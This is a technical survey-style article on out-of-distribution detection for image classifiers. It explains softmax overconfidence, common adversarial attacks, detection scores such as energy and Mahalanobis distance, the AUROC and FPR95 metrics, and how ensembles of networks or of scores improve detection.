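# Out-of-distribution detection with ensembles of detectors, and what it shares with adversarial example detection

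## The two kinds of unwanted input, and how a detector is measured

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. Adversarial example detection means recognising inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets them wrong. Most research on both concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one class from a fixed list. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these", so one trained to distinguish ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also assign an X-ray, or a square of random pixels, to one of the ten. A detector runs beside the classifier and flags inputs whose classifications nobody should rely on. Different detectors miss different inputs, so researchers often combine several into an ensemble.

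According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the term "out-of-distribution detection" comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel started from the observation that classifiers often assign high probability to wrong answers.

### Why a classifier is confident about unfamiliar inputs

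A neural classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities sum to one for every input, and they depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9, 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 99.7%, and so do logits of 5, −1 and −3. The exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a probability close to one. Standard training raises the probability of the correct class on the training inputs and does not penalize high probabilities on other inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), its average confidence was 91%.

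Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such high confidence is close to unavoidable for a large family of networks. A ReLU network, built from units that output either zero or their input, divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As a factor α grows, the scaled input αx eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the largest logit and the next grows linearly with α. If two classes have logits 0.2α and 0.1α, the confidence is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. The proof assumes only that no two classes share the same linear part in a region, which is almost always true of a normally trained network. Dividing all logits by a constant does not prevent the high confidence, because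 a larger α cancels the division.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. The evidence for overconfidence on images comes from measurements like the 91% above. Some methods fix the overconfidence by changing the classifier. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) describes a classifier with provably low confidence far from its training data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates the original classes far from the training data. A post-hoc detector works from an already trained network, so it cannot remove the overconfidence this way.

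*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) also uses linearity to explain why networks misclassify altered inputs. Suppose a linear unit has n inputs with weights of average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the unit's output by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With ε at 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and an average weight of 0.1, the output changes by nearly 10, although no single pixel has visibly changed. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

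### Definitions, and a map of the shifts

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) surveys the overlap between the two problems, and its definitions apply to both. An ideal out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a function g with g(x) = 1 if x comes from the distribution of the training data, and g(x) = 0 otherwise. Nobody can write that distribution down, so experiments use a second dataset to represent unknown inputs. For example, researchers might train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, then test the detector on a mix of held-out CIFAR-10 images and house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The second dataset normally shares no class with the training set. Every published detection rate therefore applies to a particular pair of datasets, and can be quite different for another pair.

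An adversarial example for an input x is

x' = x + d, with the size of d at most ε, and f(x') different from f(x),

where f(x) is the label the classifier assigns. Papers measure the size of d in several ways. Under the maximum norm no pixel may change by more than ε; under the Euclidean norm the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes. The limit is there to keep the content intact: an altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. So an adversarial example has a correct answer on the classifier's list, which the classifier misses. An OOD input, in the usual case, has none.

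Karunanayake and colleagues place both kinds of input on a map with two axes. One axis is semantic shift, a change in what the input shows. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox would be near OOD and a house number far OOD. The other axis is covariate shift, a change in how the same content looks. Adversarial examples sit at the near end, closest to the training data, while style changes and new domains, such as sketches in place of photographs, lie further out. Adversarial OOD combines the two shifts: an input from an unknown class that someone has also perturbed. Whether a detector should reject a sketch of a cat depends on whether the classifier can still handle sketches, and papers differ on this. Most OOD research concerns semantic shift.

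Four attacks recur in detection experiments, and they have two different aims. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, aims for a large error within the size limit. It takes a single step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss, the quantity that training minimises. Projected gradient descent (PGD) has the same aim but takes many small steps, returning to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. PGD is considerably stronger. When Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 8/255 in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, FGSM succeeded on 59% of the images and PGD on 99.9%.

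DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search instead for the smallest change that flips the label. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary until the label changes. Its perturbations were about a fifth the size of FGSM's on average, and about a tenth on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change by numerical optimisation. The term "adversarial example" therefore covers both inputs pushed as far into a wrong class as the limit allows and inputs that barely cross the boundary into one.

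### Scores and thresholds

Nearly every detector computes a score S(x) for an input x, accepts x as in-distribution if S(x) is at least a threshold λ, and rejects it otherwise. Setting λ requires no OOD data. The usual choice is the value at which 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) states the same rule in terms of a false-alarm rate. With 10,000 reference inputs and a rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 9,500th smallest of their distances from the rest of the data.

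Six base scores account for much of what later detectors combine. In each, a higher value means more in-distribution.

**Softmax confidence** is the highest class probability, max pₖ. The 91% confidence on noise shows that a high score alone doesn't mean an input is genuine, but ranking inputs by score can still help separate genuine inputs from noise. In the same experiment, a genuine digit scored higher than a noise image in 90% of pairs.

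**The largest logit**, max zₖ, leaves out the softmax normalisation. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds of classes, where an ordinary photograph can get a low softmax confidence just because several classes look alike and split the probability.

**Energy** uses all the logits. The score is the negative energy, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is a smooth version of the largest logit. It keeps the overall level that softmax discards, so the two sets of logits above, identical under softmax, score 9.003 and 5.003. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example in which a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Energy remains a standard component, and *TriScore*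 (2026) builds on it after correcting for the fact that some classes receive larger logits whatever the input.

**ODIN**, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), is softmax confidence with two changes. It divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, which nearly flattens the probabilities, so that scores differ mainly by how far the largest logit is above the average one. Before computing the logits, it also changes the input slightly in the direction that raises its confidence, which is FGSM in reverse. This tends to raise confidence more for in-distribution images than for others.

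**The nearest-neighbour score** is computed from an image's feature vector, the internal activations just before the logits. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each feature vector to length one. Their score is minus the distance to the feature vector of the k-th closest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

**The Mahalanobis score**, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures the distance from the features h(x) to the nearest class average μₖ:

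M(x) = maxₖ −(h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, shared by all classes, which describes how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. A departure in a direction where the features vary little counts more than an equal departure in a direction where they vary a lot. The full detector of Lee and colleagues adds further steps to this formula.

### Reading AUROC and FPR95

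Suppose a detector gives five in-distribution inputs the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and five OOD inputs the scores 7.5, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution input outscores a random OOD one. Pairing each of the five in-distribution inputs with each of the five OOD inputs gives 25 pairs. The in-distribution inputs scoring 9 and 8 each outscore all five OOD inputs, those scoring 7 and 6 each outscore four, and the one scoring 4 outscores three. The AUROC is therefore 21 out of 25, or 84%. Guessing gives 50%. An AUROC of 16% would mean that the detector separates the groups just as well but ranks them in reverse order.

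FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs here, reaching 95% means accepting them all, so the threshold is 4. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs at 7.5 and 5, so FPR95 is 40%. Some papers report the complement, here 60%, as the true negative rate (TNR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR). "Positive" means in-distribution, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, not a false alarm.

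If the weakest in-distribution input scores 0.5 instead of 4, AUROC falls to 72%, while FPR95 jumps to 100% because the threshold has to drop below every OOD score. The two measures can also disagree on real data, because FPR95 is sensitive to the lowest-scoring in-distribution inputs and AUROC to the whole ranking. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with energy to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%.

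The choice of training data matters at least as much. When Hendrycks and colleagues switched from softmax confidence to the largest logit, the average AUROC barely changed on CIFAR-10, from 90.08% to 90.22%, but rose from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 categories.

Tuning can also inflate a method's results. Liang and colleagues reported that ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% in one comparison, but they chose its settings using 1,000 images held out from the same OOD dataset they tested on. Lee and colleagues objected that such images are often unavailable in advance.

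Sun and colleagues compared five of the base scores on one CIFAR-10 network. The figures are FPR95 in percent, so lower is better. LSUN and iSUN contain images of scenes, and Textures contains images of surfaces.

| Score | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59.7 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| ODIN | 53.8 | 10.9 | 28.4 | 55.6 | 43.4 | 38.4 |
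| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

Energy and Mahalanobis have almost the same average but fail mostly on different datasets. Energy lets through more than half of the house numbers and a tenth of the LSUN scenes, while Mahalanobis lets through a tenth of the house numbers and two thirds of the scenes. This difference makes combining detectors attractive. ODIN and energy stay within about a point of each other on every dataset, so combining them would probably help little.

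### When unwanted inputs are rare

Neither metric accounts for how often OOD inputs occur. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1 in 100 is OOD. At the usual threshold, the detector rejects 5% of the 9,900 good inputs, which is 495 false alarms. Even if it catches all 100 OOD inputs, 83% of its alarms are false. With the nearest-neighbour average from the table, it would catch about 71 of them, and 87% of its alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be genuine, a detector that caught every OOD input could reject only about 1% of good inputs, which requires a much stricter threshold than the one at which papers report their results.

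Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, so they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). When OOD is the class to detect, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are actually OOD. But AUPR depends heavily on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set, so a figure from a test set that is half OOD does not carry over to a setting where 1 input in 100 is.

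### Three tasks that papers confuse

In clean OOD detection, the detector has to tell natural in-distribution inputs from natural OOD ones, with no attacker involved. All the detection results in the table above are for this task. In unified detection, one detector must reject both clean OOD inputs and adversarial examples aimed at the classifier. Karunanayake and colleagues use a wider term, unified robustness, which also covers methods that make the classifier answer correctly despite the perturbation. In robust OOD detection, the attacker targets the detector itself. The attacker follows the gradient of the detection score, rather than the gradient of the classifier's loss, to get an OOD input accepted or an in-distribution input rejected.

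| Task | Target of the attack | Correct decision on a perturbed cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Clean OOD detection | none | does not arise |
| Unified detection | the classifier | reject: the label is wrong |
| Robust OOD detection | the detector | accept: it is still a cat |

The last column shows why results do not transfer between the tasks. For a cat classifier, unified detection and robust OOD detection require opposite decisions on a perturbed cat image, so a method can do well at one task by making decisions that are errors in the other. Terminology can obscure this difference. The title of Lorenz and colleagues' paper refers to the adversarial robustness of OOD detectors, which suggests the robust task, but they attack only the classifier in their experiments on 16 post-hoc detectors, and they state that this is the unified task.

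## Ensembles of networks: disagreement as a warning sign

A detector can also draw on several networks, and the most direct way to get them is to train the same classifier several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the standard recipe for such a "deep ensemble":

1. Take M copies of one network architecture, five by default, and give each copy its own random starting weights.
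2. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, in its own random order.
3. Run a new input through all M networks and average their probabilities.
4. Compute a score from the average, or from the differences between the networks.

Older ensemble methods often use bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training items, and in these experiments bagging made the results worse. Different random starts made the members differ enough, because training can reach many different solutions that fit the data about equally well.

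Averaging the networks' predictions improves accuracy on ordinary inputs. On ImageNet, the error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Averaging also helped with unfamiliar inputs. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on images of letters, the averaged probabilities became more spread out across the digit classes as they added networks. The usual explanation is that all the networks have to fit the training data, so they agree near it, but nothing makes them agree elsewhere. If that is right, disagreement is a sign of an unfamiliar input.

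### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and log K when K classes share it equally. Write pₘ for the probabilities from member m, and p̄ for their average. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the standard split:

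H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty of the ensemble. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members, and I is their disagreement. I equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member and p̄. It is called mutual information because it measures how much knowing which network was chosen reduces uncertainty about the predicted label. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the common interpretation that the average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity in the data that more training would not remove, and the disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance that more data could reduce.

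Two members and two classes are enough to show how the split behaves, using natural logarithms:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The disagreement term can distinguish an ambiguous photograph from an input on which two networks confidently predict different classes, but the total cannot, because it is the same in the top three rows. When the members predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), however, the disagreement is close to zero even though they favour different classes, because neither is confident. In the bottom row, both members are confident in the same class, so no part of the split gives a warning, even if that class is wrong.

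Disagreement among M networks also has an upper limit of log M, as Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Position*. For five networks the limit is 1.61, while the total entropy over 200 classes can reach 5.30. Inputs that depart from the training data to very different degrees can therefore produce similar disagreement.

### Why members can agree on an unfamiliar input

The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and training data, so they tend to learn the same cues. In the experiment with letters, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1.

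Distance from the training data does not guarantee disagreement either. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network becomes extremely confident as an input grows without limit. This applies to every member of an ensemble, so the members disagree only if they happen to favour different classes. Aldomà and colleagues describe the bad case, in which all members extrapolate confidently and wrongly. Disagreement measures only the differences among the solutions in the ensemble, and cannot account for solutions that training never reached.

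*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, adds that disagreement is computed without explicitly comparing the new input with the training inputs. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores rely on such a comparison. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that deep ensembles capture the uncertainty that comes from randomness in training. This appears to be the larger part of epistemic uncertainty, but it excludes the part that comes from which training sample was drawn.

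Aldomà and colleagues also measured the effect, using five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a test set of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but the networks did not systematically disagree more on them than on the CIFAR-10 images. A threshold strict enough to reject most of the house numbers would also have rejected many valid images.

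### Forcing the members to differ

If members agree because they learned the same things, one remedy is to teach them different things. Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at random into five groups of 20. Each of five networks learned to classify 80 classes and treated the remaining 20 as stand-ins for OOD data. The training loss was

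classification loss + β · max(0, m + H_in − H_out)

where H_in and H_out are the average entropies on the 80 classes and on the 20 left-out ones. The second term pushes the entropy on the left-out classes up until it exceeds the other by a margin m, set at 0.4, and then stops. The detection score averages each network's highest probability and negative entropy, after the temperature scaling and a version of the input adjustment that ODIN uses. A genuine CIFAR-100 image belongs to a left-out class for exactly one network, so the other four should be confident about it. An image from none of the 100 classes should leave all five uncertain.

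The method beat ODIN on photographs. With a DenseNet, a standard image network, FPR95 fell from 44.3% to 20.5% on shrunken images from TinyImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), and from 44.0% to 16.2% on shrunken LSUN scenes. But the method did much worse than ODIN on images of uniform random noise, where FPR95 rose from 0.5% to 79.7%, and from 0.1% to 99.9% with another architecture. The left-out classes are also photographs, which may explain why they prepared the networks poorly for noise. The noise results also varied enormously depending on how the classes were randomly divided.

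It is doubtful how much of the gain came from the ensemble. Vyas and colleagues call their loss function the major factor. With five networks, AUROC on the iSUN scenes was 69.0% when the left-out images only got an extra class label, 88.3% when the loss pushed the entropies apart without limit, and 95.7% with the margin. Going from three networks to five raised AUROC from 93.5% to 95.7%, and ten or twenty networks did no better than five. Vyas and colleagues also used iSUN to choose their settings, so Lee and colleagues' objection to ODIN applies here too.

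Another approach keeps the data the same and adds a loss that penalizes similarity between members. Several such losses push the members' predictions apart. The one in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) acts on saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that a prediction depends on, so that members rely on different regions. It harmed the individual networks less than competing losses did. These losses can cause harm because a member can easily differ from the others by giving a wrong answer.

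A third option is to mix architectures. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, grouped 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks by accuracy and formed ensembles of four within each group. On shifted data, these mixed ensembles did no better than their accuracy on ordinary test data would predict.

### Does the gain come from disagreement?

Ensembles usually detect OOD inputs better than their individual members do. That does not show that disagreement is the reason, since averaging also makes a classifier more accurate and its confidence less erratic. Xia and Bouganis separated the possibilities by scoring the same ensemble in several ways. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD datasets, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and noise. All figures are percentages:

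| Score | Networks | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | FPR95 on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 86.0 | 62.1 | 59.2 |
| Energy | 1 | 88.6 | 47.7 | 46.2 |
| Entropy of the average | 5 | 88.2 | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Average entropy | 5 | 88.1 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Disagreement | 5 | 83.5 | 78.8 | 90.1 |
| Average energy | 5 | 90.2 | 43.4 | 40.1 |

Disagreement among five networks detected OOD images less well than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, it missed nine in ten OOD images. Xia and Bouganis found that the members were individually uncertain about most OOD images, which limits how much they can disagree, as with (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) above. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because a network is confident about them, where disagreement was the best score. This suggests that disagreement is most useful when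 a single network's confidence fails to reveal OOD images.

Their own explanation of why ensembles help is simpler. Each network, together with a score, is an OOD detector, and different networks make different mistakes. Suppose a detector rejects images that score below 5, and two OOD images get scores of 7 and 2 from one network and 2 and 7 from another. Each network alone accepts one of the images, but both averages are 4.5, so the ensemble rejects both. This works with any reasonable score, and averaging energy gave the best result. The table also shows that replacing entropy with energy in a single network cut FPR95 by 14 points without extra computation, and adding four more networks cut it by another 4.

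Abe and colleagues related an ensemble's disagreement to its accuracy. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, counting the correct class as 1 and the others as 0. The ensemble's Brier score is lower than the average of its members' scores by exactly the variance of their predictions, whichever class is correct. If two members predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), their scores average 0.98, the ensemble's score is 0.50, and the variance is 0.48. The variance therefore measures how much averaging improves the prediction, and this improvement can be just as large on a familiar input as on an unfamiliar one.

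Abe and colleagues then compared disagreement on ordinary and shifted test data, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on the shifted data, but among inputs with the same average uncertainty per member, it was nearly the same on both. They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had about the same Brier score. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected version of it. They conclude that a sufficiently good single network offers the same benefits as an ensemble. However, their shifted datasets contain the trained classes in altered form, so the results are relevant to covariate shift but provide little evidence about unknown classes.

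Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did test unknown classes, and found that detection can depend heavily on the random seed, which is a practical reason to use several networks. They trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their seeds. The accuracies all lay between 74.2% and 74.5%, but with RankFeat, a detector that removes the dominant pattern from the internal features before scoring, FPR95 on iNaturalist ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. Networks that perform almost equally well on familiar images can therefore behave very differently on unfamiliar ones, partly by chance, and a published comparison of two detectors on a single network can come out differently with another seed.

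Fang and colleagues averaged the networks' logits or features and then computed one score, whereas some statistical methods combine a p-value from each network. With four networks, RankFeat's average FPR95 on iNaturalist fell from 63.1% to 40.9%, and its standard deviation from 14.0 to 5.4 points. The gains were smaller for scores based on logits, with energy falling from 55.3% to 49.2% and softmax confidence from 58.4% to 53.4%. The best single network with RankFeat came close to the ensemble, at 46.6%, but identifying that network requires OOD data. The ensemble was weaker when its networks were made by slightly shifting the weights of one trained network instead of being trained independently.

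Fang and colleagues compared an ensemble with a larger network that had about as many parameters, whereas Abe and colleagues matched the two on predictive performance. Three DenseNet-121 networks have about 24 million parameters together, and one ResNet-50 has about 26 million. With the energy score, the three networks let through 49.7% of the iNaturalist images and the ResNet-50 let through 57.1%, which is no better than a single DenseNet-121. With GradNorm, a score based on gradients, the ResNet-50 generally did better than the three networks. These results need not contradict those of Abe and colleagues, because a larger network may well replace an ensemble when it predicts equally well, and extra parameters alone do not ensure that it does.

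Some newer results favour disagreement. Hofman and colleagues compared three disagreement measures for OOD detection with CIFAR-10 and found that mutual information worked better than the squared differences between members' probabilities or a measure that registers only differences in the top class. Their comparison does not show whether any of the three beats an averaged energy score. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) includes a more direct comparison on hospital records, with intensive-care patients as in-distribution data and newborns as OOD. Disagreement among five networks reached an AUROC of 75.2%, against 70.1% for softmax confidence. So disagreement's poor results on ImageNet do not carry over to every kind of data. For large image classifiers, though, the evidence supports averaging a good score over the members and using disagreement at most as an addition.

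### Cost, and ensembles made from one network

Five networks take five times the computation to train and to run, and five times the storage. A common substitute is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing so afterwards, so repeated runs of one network give different answers. Only one network has to be trained and stored, but each prediction still needs several runs. In experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout gave confident predictions for some of the letters for which a deep ensemble gave uncertain predictions.

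Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds the members from a network that has already finished training. For each member, the method adds a random change to the weights of a hidden layer, which alters the layer's output from h(x) to h̃(x). It then refits the next layer, with original weights W₀ and b₀, by choosing the W and b that minimise

Σₓ ‖W h̃(x) + b − (W₀ h(x) + b₀)‖² + λ(‖W − W₀‖² + ‖b − b₀‖²)

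The sum runs over a calibration set of in-distribution inputs (1,024 images for CIFAR-10). The first term makes the refitted layer reproduce its original output on those inputs, and the second keeps its weights close to the old ones. The correction cancels the random change on any input where the change has effects like those on the calibration set. On other inputs, part of the change remains, and the members' predictions diverge because each member has a different random change.

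On CIFAR-10, this method had a lower FPR95 than a deep ensemble of five networks, at 33.1% against 40.4% for near OOD images and 18.2% against 19.5% for far ones. The deep ensemble was still more accurate at classification (96.6% against 95.6%), which suggests that ensembles do not improve detection only by being more accurate. However, the detection score was the entropy of the averaged probabilities, so the result does not show that disagreement works well by itself.

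Training the base network took 8,010 seconds, and building the ensemble added at most about 100. Training 50 separate networks would have taken more than four and a half days. The method saves only training time, because 50 members take about as long to run however they were made. On ImageNet, with a large pretrained network, the method beat softmax confidence but did worse than a Mahalanobis score from the same network, with an AUROC of 76.5% against 78.8% on near OOD images and 87.9% against 92.6% on far ones. Quint also notes that the members won't disagree on an unfamiliar input if the correction happens to work for it.

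*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) proposes another substitute for a deep ensemble, designed for large pretrained models. With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, its average disagreement was 3.4 times as high on OOD images as on familiar ones, compared with 3.2 times for a deep ensemble. Such ratios are weak evidence of how well a method detects OOD images, because they don't account for how much the two groups' scores overlap. In the hospital experiment above, the disagreement measure with the highest ratio, 2.72, had a slightly lower AUROC than mutual information, whose ratio was 2.32.

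### Disagreement in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions one after another, and each action affects what it observes next. The ensemble's members are usually models that predict the next state from the current state and action. If member m of the M members predicts ŝₘ and the average prediction is s̄, the disagreement is (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖². A high value means the situation is more likely to be abnormal.

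*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent has to land a spacecraft. Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to 30 normal flights and then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and altered dynamics, with 20 flights for each. The fault began at step 166 of at most 500. Scores from several detectors, including ensemble disagreement, drifted upwards late in normal flights, so they compared faulty and normal flights at the same time steps. The table gives averages over the nine faults for five of the detectors. False alarms are the share of normal steps flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the faulty ones. The delay is the number of steps from the fault to the first alarm, and a flight with no alarm is given a delay of 334.

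| Detector | AUROC (%) | False alarms (%) | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic ensemble dynamics model | 87.4 | 37.8 | 272 |
| Time-series features | 83.9 | 38.4 | 49 |
| Kernel density | 73.0 | 60.9 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 72.0 | 64.2 | 132 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9 | 74.3 | 109 |

The detector with the highest AUROC is also an ensemble of predictive models, but it doesn't use disagreement as its signal. It draws several predictions from each member and measures how far the closest one is from the state that actually followed. This is probably one reason for its lead. If an engine suddenly produces more thrust, models trained on the same normal flights can all wrongly predict the old motion, so they agree despite the change. Comparing their predictions with the next state reveals the error. An image classifier can't be checked this way because the correct label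 doesn't become available after it makes a prediction.

The benchmark covers one agent in one simple environment, and for some faults no detector worked well. The best AUROC was 69.7% for delayed observations and 63.6% for dynamics that changed only when the main engine fired. The winning detector was also slow to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score it had given to held-out normal data, and its first alarm came an average of 272 steps after the fault. The detector based on time-series features, which summarises recent observations with simple statistics and uses no ensemble, took an average of 49 steps.

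## Combining several scores from one network

One trained network can also provide several detectors, because the base scores use its logits and features in different ways. Adding a score usually takes far less compute than adding a network, since most scores need only the logits and features from one forward pass.

### Why the scores miss different inputs

*SABRE* (2026) sorts post-hoc scores into two families. Softmax confidence, ODIN and energy use the classifier's output, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores use the geometry of the internal features. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, explain what the output leaves out by splitting the feature vector h into two perpendicular parts. If w is the weight vector of the predicted class, then

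h = h∥ + h⊥, with h∥ = (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The logit of the predicted class is w·h, which depends only on h∥, the part of h along w. With w = (1, 0), the feature vectors (10, 2) and (10, −7) both give a logit of 10. If the training images of that class all have a second feature near 2, (10, −7) is suspicious, but its logit is normal. An OOD image with a large h∥ can therefore get a high confidence no matter how odd its other features are.

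Distances in feature space use the whole feature vector, but they have their own weaknesses. The covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score becomes hard to estimate when there are many features. A few training images can also become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of inputs, which makes some OOD images appear close to the training data.

Papers disagree about which inputs each family misses. Yang and colleagues give near OOD images as an example of what output scores miss. Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, says that output scores do well on near OOD but are overconfident on far OOD, and that distance scores have the opposite pattern. Results from Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, partly support Rakotoarivony. With CIFAR-100, energy,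 an output score, beat the Mahalanobis distance score by 20 points of AUROC on near OOD and by 7 on far OOD. The distance score was therefore closer to energy on far OOD, but still worse.

### No score is best for every network

Yang and colleagues tested 16 existing scores on five networks. The nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 81.5% with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. With a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on ImageNet, its average was 44.8%, which is worse than guessing. The energy score averaged 80.3% and 79.3% on the same two networks.

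Those networks differ in both architecture and training data. To isolate the effect of training, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, with eight OOD datasets, and divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation, the pairing of network and detector for 21%, the choice of network by itself for 10%, and the choice of detector by itself for only 7%. When they left out near OOD data, on which most detectors struggle, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

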